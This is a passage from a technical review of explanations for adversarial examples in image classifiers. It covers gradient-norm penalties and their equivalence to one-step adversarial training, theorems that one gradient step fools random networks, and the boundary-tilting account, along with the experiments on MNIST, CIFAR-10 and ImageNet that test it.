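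Training on FGSM examples therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. With Euclidean attacks, the penalty is on the gradient's length instead. Drucker and LeCun proposed this second penalty in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) had already derived dual-norm penalties from worst-case perturbations, but did not compare the two kinds of training in experiments. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that, for linear classifiers, adversarial training essentially penalises the dual norm of the weights at any perturbation size. For other models, its theorem gives only an upper bound.

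A gradient penalty measures the combined effect of all the layers at a particular image, so it also avoids the overestimate that spoiled the 2014 weight-decay experiment.

### How well gradient norms predict vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the rule on convolutional networks of identical design, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks, seven-step PGD attacks, or a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the class scores, and varied the strength of each method. They then attacked every network with PGD at a max-norm budget of 0.5% of the pixel range.

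When plotted by average gradient norm and vulnerability, the networks fell almost on a single curve, so a network's gradient norm was enough to predict its vulnerability, whatever its training method. Gradient penalties and the matching one-step adversarial training also gave nearly identical results at each strength, as expected from their equivalence. PGD training, which can respond to changes in the gradient between steps, offered no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the one-step methods, which suggests that curvature did not matter much at this budget. Other attacks, including FGSM and several Euclidean ones, changed the scale of the curve but not its shape.

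Other groups found the same trend. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained eight small MNIST networks for each chosen gradient size. An iterative attack with ε = 0.3 succeeded more often on the networks with larger gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that, in a network that separates 8s from 9s, stronger weight decay reduced both the input gradients and the errors under attack.

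These results are good evidence that large gradients are associated with vulnerability, and the CIFAR-10 comparison suggests that first-order vulnerability is a large part of the total at small budgets. But the budgets were very small, at 0.5% in the main experiment and 0.08% in the image-size experiments. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times the first and 39 times the second. The 0.08% budget is only about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

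Even at 0.08%, the linear approximation was noticeably inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to the largest size, the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it, so the first-order rule predicted about half of the actual rise in loss. Gradient norms can therefore rank networks correctly while underestimating how much each network's loss rises. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this inaccuracy may be why PGD training works better in practice than one-step training.

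The loss gradient for a single image can also mislead, because it shrinks when the network is confident, even if the class scores remain easy to change. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 withstood ten-step PGD on 0.25% of images. Its gradient norm averaged 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack, which does not rely on the loss gradient alone, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients are uninformative.

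### Gradient penalties at standard budgets

A gradient penalty uses only the slope at unmodified images, so its success against strong attacks is a fairly direct test of how far the first-order argument extends. One reason to expect failure was an earlier objection, repeated in *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019), that such penalties constrain a network only very near its training examples.

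A second objection applies even if the network is exactly linear over the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves that, within one linear region, a form of PGD training is equivalent to penalising the largest change a perturbation can make to the whole list of class scores. The input gradient measures only the change in the loss, which is a single number, and the paper argues that penalising this gradient gives too little protection against iterative attacks.

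Experiments have been kinder to the penalty. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) found it competitive with adversarial training, and used attacks without gradients to rule out masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then applied the penalty that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had proposed, with different weights, to a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

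| Training | Clean images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD training at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255 the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training, at about 60% of the computing cost, without training on a single perturbed image. It fell further behind as the budget grew, which is what one would expect if the first-order term explains less and less of the damage over longer distances. (The gap at the two smaller budgets might be wider if the PGD training had used those budgets too.)

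The result strongly supports the importance of gradients, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their size, because the penalty made the network more nearly linear as well as flatter. It reduced the curvature of the loss relative to the gradient by more than three orders of magnitude. At the original images, the network's gradients were as small on average as those of the PGD-trained network, but both the gradients and the loss grew faster along the direction of an attack.

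How well the penalty works also depends on the activation function. A ResNet-50 trained this way had 6.82% robust accuracy and 16.94% clean accuracy with ReLUs, but 30.00% and 60.34% with GELUs, which are smooth. The GELU results are close to those of PGD training. A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to reduce it. The penalty did help the CIFAR-10 networks of 2018, which also used ReLUs, but the attacks on them were only about a third as large.

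At this budget, one-step adversarial training no longer behaves like a gradient penalty. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same transformer on FGSM examples, it withstood PGD almost as well as the penalised network for about 40 passes through the data, but then its accuracy under PGD collapsed. By pass 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but under 10% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network never collapsed this way. The two methods have the same objective to first order, so the difference must come from higher-order terms. The FGSM-trained network had learned to resist the single step without becoming robust to other perturbations of the same size.

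## Proofs that one gradient step fools random networks

The square-root law gives the size of a random network's gradient at a single input. The linearity hypothesis also requires the gradient to stay roughly the same over the distance an attacker has to move, which the law does not show. Since 2020, theorists have proved that it does for most networks with random weights, and their theorems are the strongest formal support for the hypothesis.

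The theorems all apply to a network with one output, whose sign is the predicted class. The weights are independent Gaussians, scaled as at the start of training. The input x is fixed before the weights are drawn and has Euclidean length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. A random network has not learned any task, so "adversarial example" here refers only to a perturbation, much shorter than x, that flips the sign of the output.

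The theorems show that random nonlinear networks are about as easy to fool as a random linear function w · x. If the weight vector w points in a random direction, the magnitude of w · x is typically about ‖w‖ × ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions and ‖ ‖ denotes Euclidean length. The nearest sign change is then about ‖x‖/√d away, which is 1/28 of the input's length for an MNIST digit and 1/388 for an ImageNet photograph.

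### Networks whose layers shrink

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) considers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed nonzero input x and most choices of weights, an attacker who follows the gradient changes the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. The attacker recomputes the gradient continuously, a process that gradient descent with very small steps approximates.

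The proof shows that the gradient can't become small near x. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero. Each matrix has far more columns than rows, so the active columns alone keep the gradient's length above a constant everywhere within roughly √(log d) of x. The output at x is at most about √(log d), so following the gradient for that distance is enough to push the output past zero.

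This argument requires the gradient to stay large but not to keep its direction. Because the attacker's path may bend, the theorem explains why gradient attacks succeed without showing that the network is nearly linear. It also holds for any distribution of inputs, even for tasks where some other classifier would be robust. Daniely and Schacham contrast this with geometric arguments in which the inputs are spread so evenly over a sphere or cube that every classifier must fail.

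### One step in a two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved near-linearity itself. Their network has k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) × (a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ · x))

Here ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random, and each wᵢ is a Gaussian vector of length about 1. The proof has four steps:

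1. The output is about 1. Each wᵢ · x has a typical size of 1, and the k terms have random signs, so their sum grows only as √k and the division by √k cancels this. With ReLUs the typical output is 0.71.
2. The gradient's length is also about 1, in line with the square-root law, since each of its d coordinates has a typical size of about 1/√d. With ReLUs, the length is again about 0.71.
3. The gradient barely changes over a step of length 1. If ψ is smooth, the network's curvature in any fixed direction is about 1/d. Even in the worst direction it is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient changes by about that much.
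4. The output therefore changes almost exactly as the first-order approximation predicts, and a step of length about 1 against the gradient flips its sign. The input has length √d, so the step is relatively tiny.

Suppose the output is 0.7 and the gradient's length is 0.7. A step of length 1.5 against the gradient should lower the output by 1.05, to −0.35. If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length along the way, the prediction is off by at most 0.105, so the output still changes sign.

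ReLUs complicate the third step because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. What matters is how many units switch. Take a step of length 1 at right angles to x, chosen without looking at the weights. The chance that it switches a given unit is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by π, which is about 1.1% for d = 784. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, the step crosses more than a hundred borders between linear regions, but the gradient changes by only about 15% of its length. For d = 150,528 the change is about 4%. A network can therefore be nearly linear over a perturbation that crosses many regions. (An attacker's step does depend on the weights, so the actual proof bounds the change for all short steps at once.)

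Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. They also note that, for ReLUs, the attacker could step along a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ instead of the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so it works for most inputs. It works because max(0, t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, so half of every ReLU is exactly linear, and the linear halves sum to a linear function whose gradient points in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly predicted that a perturbation made for one image would often work on others.

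The ReLU theorem requires a width k between roughly d(log d)² and exp(d^0.24), a condition that describes the limit of very large d. If the unstated constants are 1, the width for an MNIST-sized input would have to be at least 35,000 and at most about 140, which is impossible. In practice the result holds far more widely. Bubeck and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs at each size. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped the output's sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger d and k.

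### Deeper networks, other activations and convolutions

In a deep network, a change in one layer's active units affects every later layer. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) split the total change in the gradient into one term per layer, each covering the units that switch in that layer. They bound each term for every possible short perturbation by using the narrowest earlier layer. Every perturbation must pass through that layer, which limits how many different ways perturbations can affect what follows. They prove that one gradient step of relative size about 1/√d flips the output's sign in networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest.

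The constants in the theorem worsen exponentially with depth, and some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues show that if depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function. Its output then has the same sign at all nearby inputs, so no adversarial example exists among them.

In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit on width. The earlier limits had left open the odd possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones. Montanari and Wu also allowed almost any continuous, non-constant activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial.

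They can do this because they prove that the network is nearly linear around x only along the gradient, the one direction the attacker uses, instead of in every direction. This is still difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. But in a two-layer network, the slopes of the hidden units at x depend on the first-layer weights only through their products with x. Once those products are known, the part of each weight vector at right angles to x is still random, so the proof can treat it as freshly drawn. For the attack to succeed with probability approaching 1, the step must grow slowly with d, because the output is occasionally much larger than usual.

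Near-linearity explains why adversarial examples are easy to find, but they can exist without it. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any set that covers a fair share of it, a property called isoperimetry. So if a network's output is positive on a fair share of inputs and negative on a fair share, almost every input has an adversarial example nearby. Montanari and Wu suspect that a single gradient step may fail to find one in very deep random networks, because the function becomes rougher with depth.

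*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) relies on isoperimetry alone. A convolutional layer takes a list of channel values at each position in the image. Rotating all these lists in the same way does not change the random network's average behaviour. If about half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one, a small rotation changes the sign for nearly every input. The proof does not use linearity and gives no method for finding the perturbation. The guaranteed distance depends mainly on the number of channels, so the bound is useless for an ordinary image classifier's input, since a colour photograph has only three.

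Some months later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output, where d is now the count of all the numbers in the image. The proof again combines a bounded output with a gradient that isn't small and barely changes. It adds a new bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input, obtained by treating each spatial frequency separately. The theorem excludes ReLU networks, though Daniely and Mehalel expect it to extend to them. It also requires the number of input channels to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is about 10.8 for a 224 × 224 image, so three colour channels are probably too few.

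The conditions differ as follows:

| Theorem | Activation | Depth | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | One hidden layer | About d(log d)² to exp(d^0.24) | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Fixed | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
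| Montanari and Wu | Almost any | Fixed | Any, if it grows with d | One step |
| Daniely, convolutional | ReLU | Fixed | More channels than a logarithm of the input size | None given |
| Daniely, convolutional | Odd, such as tanh | Any | Any | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel, convolutional | Smooth | Fixed | Limited growth between layers | One step |

All these results use Gaussian weights, apart from the ±1 output weights in the two-layer proof. Daniely's theorem for odd activations is more general because it requires only that the first layer's weights have no preferred direction.

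The proofs support the linearity hypothesis mainly by showing that a network of nonlinear units can be nearly linear as a whole over the distance an attacker needs. Goodfellow and colleagues had inferred this from how engineers design networks. But the proofs cover random networks, which nobody uses as classifiers, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

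### Networks trained close to their starting weights

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each unit's weights barely move from their initial values, which theorists call lazy training. A network trained this way is almost linear in its weights, which is different from being linear in its input, but it keeps much of its random initial structure.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks of width m, with inputs of dimension d scaled to length 1. No unit's weight vector moves more than C/√m from its random starting value, for some constant C. The paper proves that, for a given input and most random starts, one gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the prediction of every network within this range. This holds for any training method, so adversarial training can't help unless the weights move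 further.

The proof shows that the earlier argument still holds after training in this range. Moving each of the m weight vectors by C/√m changes the output by at most C, so the output stays moderate. Only about √m of the m units can switch on or off at a given input, a share that vanishes as m grows, so the gradient stays large and nearly constant. Therefore, for any distribution of inputs of length 1, these networks have a robust error of at least 90% at a budget of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

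The width must lie between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), again up to constants. With constants of 1, no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about three million, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee for ordinary images. The experiments are more relevant. Wang and colleagues trained networks to separate MNIST 0s from 1s, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. All the networks had a test error below 1%, and the perturbation needed to fool them shrank roughly as 1/√d.

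They then applied adversarial training with PGD while keeping the weights within a set distance of their initial values. On full-size digits, with perturbations a fifth as long as the image vector, robust accuracy fell quickly to zero if that distance was below about 25/√m. Slightly above it, training produced networks that withstood PGD completely. At least on this very easy task, the vulnerability in the theorem therefore comes from keeping the weights too close to their random initial values.

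In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) studied wide networks learning quadratic functions from unlimited data. They likewise found that lazy training can worsen robustness when the random starting weights are badly scaled, and they also found trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

### Data in a low-dimensional subspace

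Some weights can keep their random starting values even when training changes the rest of the network a lot. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the weights attached to it never affect the loss, so gradient descent never changes them. After training, the network still responds to that pixel according to those random weights.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, generalise this to data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, with ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Each training update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it stays within the subspace. The part of the vector that points out of the subspace keeps its initial value. (They train only the first layer.) With high probability, the gradient's component outside the subspace has a length of at least

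√(share of units active × ℓ/d × ½)

If half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.35, regardless of the training labels or how long training lasts. Moving an image along the unused dimensions brings it no closer to any real image of the other class.

Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 of MNIST's 784 dimensions and 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 contain 95% of each dataset's variance. The other dimensions contain the remaining 5%, so training does affect the weights in those directions. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting account concerns this effect.

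A large gradient alone doesn't prove that a nearby adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues construct one. They add up the out-of-subspace weights of all units that push the output towards the other class, and subtract those of the units that push it towards the current class. This gives a single direction that, with its sign reversed for the opposite class, fools the network on any input in the subspace. The length of the perturbation needed is proportional to the network's output at that input. For inputs classified with the smallest margin, they estimate that this length is tiny compared with the input, because training effectively stops once the margin is moderately large.

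This perturbation is not a gradient step. The gradient includes only the units active at x, and Melamed and colleagues could not rule out that a step along it would activate other units that cancel its effect. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), where m is the number of hidden units. For an MNIST-sized input, that allows at most three hidden units. They call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof, and the bound on the gradient doesn't need it.

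Since the unused weights keep their starting values, smaller starting values should make attacks harder. Reducing the initial variance from 1/d to about 1/d² cuts the out-of-subspace gradient to at most 1/√d, and the attacker then needs a perturbation about as long as the input. Penalising the squared weights during training also works, because it shrinks the unused weights at every step and training on the data does not restore them.

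Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions and artificial data from a 28-dimensional sphere. With smaller starting weights, PGD needed longer perturbations when it could leave the data's subspace. When it had to stay inside the subspace, they made almost no difference, so leftover random weights cannot explain the adversarial examples found inside it.

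## The boundary tilting account

Tanay and Griffin built their 2016 explanation of adversarial examples on directions in which images do vary, but only slightly.

The boundary tilting account starts from the idea that natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, roughly a thin sheet. A classifier's decision boundary has to cross the sheet between the two classes, but it also extends beyond the sheet, where there are no training images to fix its position. A boundary that crosses the sheet at a right angle and one that crosses it along the same line at a shallow angle classify every image on the sheet identically. An attacker has to move an image along the sheet towards the other class to cross the upright boundary. The tilted boundary lies close above or below the images, so a short step off the sheet is enough to cross it, though a random step of the same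 length rarely would.

Both of these boundaries can be flat, so Tanay and Griffin agree with Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity. But they deny that linearity is enough to cause them. As a counterexample, they give an artificial problem with half-black and half-white images, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples.

### Mirror images and the deviation angle

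Researchers usually judge an attack by the size of its perturbation, but there is no obvious size at which a perturbed image stops being adversarial and simply becomes an image of the other class. Tanay and Griffin use a stricter test for linear classifiers. If c is the weight vector scaled to length 1, an image's score s is its signed distance from the boundary, and its mirror image is

x − 2s · c

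The mirror image lies equally far beyond the boundary, so the classifier is as confident about it as about the original, but in favour of the other class. A classifier is free of adversarial examples, on their definition, only if mirroring turns each class exactly into the other. Hardly any real pair of classes could pass this test, and a mirror image that fails it may differ visibly from the original. (Whether visible changes to MNIST digits count as adversarial is a separate dispute.)

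The nearest centroid classifier assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Its boundary perpendicularly bisects the line between the two means, so it is the only linear boundary that mirrors one mean onto the other. The nearest centroid classifier is therefore the only linear classifier that could pass the test. For any other linear classifier, the deviation angle δ is the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the means.

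Let i and j be the two means, and m the mirror image of i. Tanay and Griffin define adversarial strength as

arctan(distance from m to j ÷ distance from m to i)

The strength is zero if m equals j. It approaches a right angle as m approaches i, because a tiny change to the average image then produces an equally confident wrong answer.

For example, suppose the means are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the boundary passes through their midpoint with weight vector c = (0.5, 0.866), which is at 60° to the horizontal. The mean at (−1, 0) has a score of −0.5, and its mirror image is (−0.5, 0.866). This point is 1 away from the original mean and 1.73 away from the other, and the arctangent of 1.73 is 60°. In general, if the means are 2h apart, the two distances are 2h cos δ and 2h sin δ, so the strength is δ. The strength equals δ only when the boundary passes near the midpoint. If the boundary lies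 closer to one mean, that class has stronger adversarial examples than the other.

### Tilting in a low-variance direction

Suppose a linear classifier's score is u + t · v, where u is an image's position in a useful direction and v is its position in a direction where images barely vary. The standard deviation of u is 1, that of v is 0.001, and t is the tangent of the boundary's tilt angle. At t = 6.3, the extra term t · v is typically only about 0.006, so it changes the label only of images already very close to the boundary. But the weight vector is now 6.4 units long, up from 1 at t = 0, so an attacker whose perturbation is limited in Euclidean length can change the score 6.4 times as much.

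To calculate how many labels change, assume that u and v are independent, normally distributed and centred on the boundary. Stretching the v axis by a factor of 1,000 makes the cloud of images circular. The share of a circular cloud that lies between two lines through its centre is the angle between the lines divided by 180°. For a tilt from t₁ to t₂, this gives

share of labels changed = (arctan(0.001 · t₂) − arctan(0.001 · t₁)) ÷ 180°

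Tanay and Griffin's own example is a tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle, which changes 0.2% of classifications. The same formula gives the last two rows here:

| Tilt (share of a right angle) | t | Labels changed since 10% | Distance from boundary of an image at u = 1, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | – | 0.99 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 99% | 64 | 2% | 0.016 |
| 99.9% | 637 | 18% | 0.0016 |

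If the data did not vary at all along the direction v, the boundary could tilt almost to a right angle without changing any labels. So if the data barely vary in some direction, then for any linear classifier there is another that performs almost equally well but has much stronger adversarial examples.

The boundary tilting account is compatible with the dot-product argument of 2014. An attacker's gain depends on the size of the weights, and tilting explains how the weights can become large while the scores of ordinary images stay the same. The two accounts differ on the role of dimension. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the tilting formula, and enlarging MNIST digits to 200 × 200 pixels did not make Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers easier to fool. A larger input may still have more low-variance directions in which the boundary can tilt.

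### Three types of adversarial example

The fact that a boundary can tilt at little cost doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin divide adversarial examples according to what the tilt achieves:

- **Type 0** examples affect the nearest centroid classifier, which has no tilt.
- **Type 1** examples affect classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier needs to. They are the price of better accuracy.
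- **Type 2** examples affect classifiers that tilt further than that. Some less tilted classifier would be at least as accurate, so the extra vulnerability brings no benefit.

Tanay and Griffin attribute type 2 examples to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental features of its training images. The classifier may be unable to classify a few mislabelled or unusual images correctly using the main differences between the classes, but it can separate them using small accidental differences in directions along which the images vary little.

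### Regularisation and tilt on MNIST

To test this, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to separate MNIST 3s from 7s. A support vector machine is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, and a parameter sets the penalty for training images that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. They tried seven values of this parameter, from 0.00001 to 10, with lower values giving stronger regularisation.

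The deviation angle δ rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this parameter, from 0.048 of a right angle under the strongest regularisation to 0.92 under the weakest. This increase reduced the average distance from the images to the boundary by a factor of about eight, since that distance is proportional to cos δ. Test error was lowest when the parameter was 0.01. Above that value, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

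Under strong regularisation, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. With less regularisation they picked up other smooth patterns, and in the overfitted classifiers they looked like random noise. Tanay and Griffin split the part of the weights at right angles to the line between the two averages into 27 bands, from the directions where digits vary most to those where they vary least. Low-variance bands became prominent only in the overfitted classifiers. The weights never had any component in the bands with no variance, because the training images don't differ in those directions and so can't be separated along them.

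Tanay and Griffin later explained why regularisation controls the angle in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018). A linear score is an image's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. A support vector machine's loss for an image is 1 minus its score (counted as positive on the correct side), or zero if the score is above 1. Strong regularisation keeps the weights so short that every score is below 1. Every image then contributes to the loss, so training reduces it by increasing the average distance from the boundary, which is greatest when δ is zero. With long weights, most correctly classified images have no effect on the loss. The few misclassified images then determine the angle, and tilting the boundary is the easiest way to fit them.

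The effect of regularisation depends on how the data are rescaled beforehand. Two standard methods magnify tiny variations. Pixel normalisation rescales the data so that every pixel varies equally, and whitening does the same for every principal component (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them). If the data have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, a weight of 1 on the rescaled input acts like a weight of 1,000 on the original, but the regulariser penalises it as a weight of 1.

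After pixel normalisation, the deviation angle was 0.95 of a right angle, larger than for any of the seven earlier classifiers, even though Tanay and Griffin had tuned the regularisation for best performance. An attacker could change the predicted class by altering pixels near the edge of the image that weren't part of the digit. After whitening, the angle rounded to 1.00, and a change with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the class. That figure comes partly from rounding errors, which had given a little variance to components that should have had none. Ignoring components below some minimum variance would avoid this.

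Both classifiers had slightly lower test errors, at 1.2% and 1.5%, than the ones trained on raw pixels. Strong tilt therefore doesn't always come with poor test accuracy. This result also makes the types harder to apply, because a tilt that improves accuracy belongs to type 1 unless some less tilted boundary is just as accurate. Tanay and Griffin call these examples type 2 without identifying such a boundary.

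### Weight decay in neural networks

The noise-like perturbations that fooled the overfitted classifiers resembled those that fool GoogLeNet, which are also faint and have no visible meaning. Tanay and Griffin therefore hypothesised that adversarial examples in deep networks are also type 2, caused by overfitting and some nonlinear equivalent of tilting. They had not tested any deep networks and did not know whether such networks could be regularised well enough to remove the problem.

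In their 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin tested weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, by training two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The copy with 1,000 times stronger weight decay had a lower test error (1.2% against 1.6%). Fooling it also took larger perturbations, which looked more meaningful, but Tanay and Griffin compared perturbations on only one example of each digit. Goodfellow and colleagues had found no benefit from weight decay in 2014, but they had penalised the absolute values of the weights in a different network.

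Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, revisited the 2014 logistic regression that FGSM had fooled on 99% of 3s and 7s. They set the starting weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and added weight decay. The same attack then fooled the classifier on 59% of images, but the classifier's error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. On CIFAR-10, weight decay helped a four-layer convolutional network much less, raising its accuracy under PGD by about 3 to 6 percentage points at perturbation budgets below 16/255. At larger budgets the network without weight decay did better, but its accuracy was only about 15%.

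Weight decay also makes a modest difference to adversarially trained networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 8/255 by 5.06 percentage points, and that finer tuning could improve robustness only to a limited extent.

Galloway and colleagues maintain that most adversarial examples found in practice are type 2, but these gains from weight decay are small if overfitting is the main cause. Tanay and Griffin themselves write that weight decay seems to help less as models become more nonlinear. Its weak effect doesn't refute tilting, because the whitening experiment showed that a penalty on weights can fail to prevent tilt when those weights don't act directly on pixels, and most weights in a deep network don't. Weight decay also has other effects, so even a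 large gain would not have proved that tilting was the cause.

### Where the boundaries of trained networks lie

A more direct test is to find the shortest perturbation that changes a network's classification and see which way it points. If the boundary is tilted, the perturbation should point mostly in directions where images vary little.

Melamed and colleagues plotted the decision boundary of a two-layer ReLU network trained on seven points along a line in the plane. With ordinary training of all the layers, the boundary passed close to the line. Smaller initial weights or weight decay moved it much further away, as in their theory. This shows that a nonlinear network's boundary can lie close to the data in a direction in which the data do not vary, although seven points on a line are much simpler data than photographs.

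Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, studied twelve convolutional networks trained on small colour images, including CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. For each of 10,000 images, Mouton found a nearby boundary point and measured how much of the perturbation from the image to that point lay along each principal component. The top components, which account for 70% of the variance in the images, contained about 1% of the perturbation or less, while the lowest components, which account for only 1% of the variance, contained roughly 40% to 80% of the perturbation.

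This fits the tilting account, but a random direction would give a similar result. Most of the variance in CIFAR-10 lies in a small share of the components, so a random perturbation would lie almost entirely in the others. The pattern could therefore come from weights left over from initialization as easily as from overfitting. The middle components are more informative. Each contributed more on average than each of the lowest ones, so the networks probably used these middle directions to classify images. In each set of networks, the most accurate network and the median one also had similar distributions, though one might expect a clearer difference if overfitting caused the tilt.

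Shamir (2021) adapts the idea to curved boundaries in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, which proposes that training has two phases. The boundary first moves close to the sheet of images, usually quickly, and then slowly forms shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side. An attacker again needs only a short step off the sheet, but the boundary runs alongside it instead of cutting through it at a slant. On this account, adversarial training mainly deepens the bulges. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) stays closer to the original theory and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Adversarial perturbations would then have to move images towards the other class, which would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

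The strongest evidence against a simple version of tilting comes from Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They restricted perturbations to one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measured how far each image was from the boundary within that band. Images vary a lot in their low frequencies, which are broad patterns of light and dark, and much less in their high frequencies, which are fine textures. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones, the reverse of what tilting would suggest. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even.

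They also trained a ten-layer network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 in that dimension and 12.4 in the other 99 combined. If the boundary were flat, those distances would mean a deviation angle of about 11°. The classes were easy to separate, however, so the network was unlikely to overfit.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Mouton's. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared bands with equal numbers of dimensions, whereas Mouton added up the contributions of all the low-variance components. A network may respond weakly to each fine pattern and still be vulnerable to thousands of them together. Adversarial training also increased the distance to the boundary most in the high frequencies, as expected if it removes tilt. But on ImageNet that distance had already been much larger than the perturbations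 used in training, so it is unclear whether there was much tilt to remove.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then changed the images to find out why the boundary lies where it does. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on MNIST and ImageNet, the close and distant directions largely swapped too, so the pattern depends on the data, not just the architecture. When they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the network trained on them became almost insensitive to those frequencies. A few more rounds of training on the filtered images had the same effect on a network that had previously used high frequencies. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, training can't change the weights in directions that the data lack. Convolution may explain the difference, because it uses the same few filter weights for every frequency.

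The network trained on the filtered images lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test images, but an ordinary network classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only in directions that help to separate the classes in the training data. If so, the CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to fine patterns because they contained useful information about the classes, and its vulnerability to small changes in them need not result from overfitting.

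## Accounts that place the cause in what networks learn

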